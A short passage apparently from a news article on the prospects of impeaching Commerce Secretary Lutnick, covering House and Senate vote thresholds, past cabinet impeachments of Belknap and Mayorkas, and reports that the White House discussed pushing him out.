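Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats from 3 January, and the House can impeach by a simple majority. Removing an official takes the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so Democrats would need Republican votes. The House has impeached only two cabinet secretaries, William Belknap in 1876 and Alejandro Mayorkas in 2024, and the Senate convicted neither. Trump could dismiss Lutnick much sooner. Reuters reported in November that senior White House officials had discussed pushing him out, but Trump has publicly stood by him.
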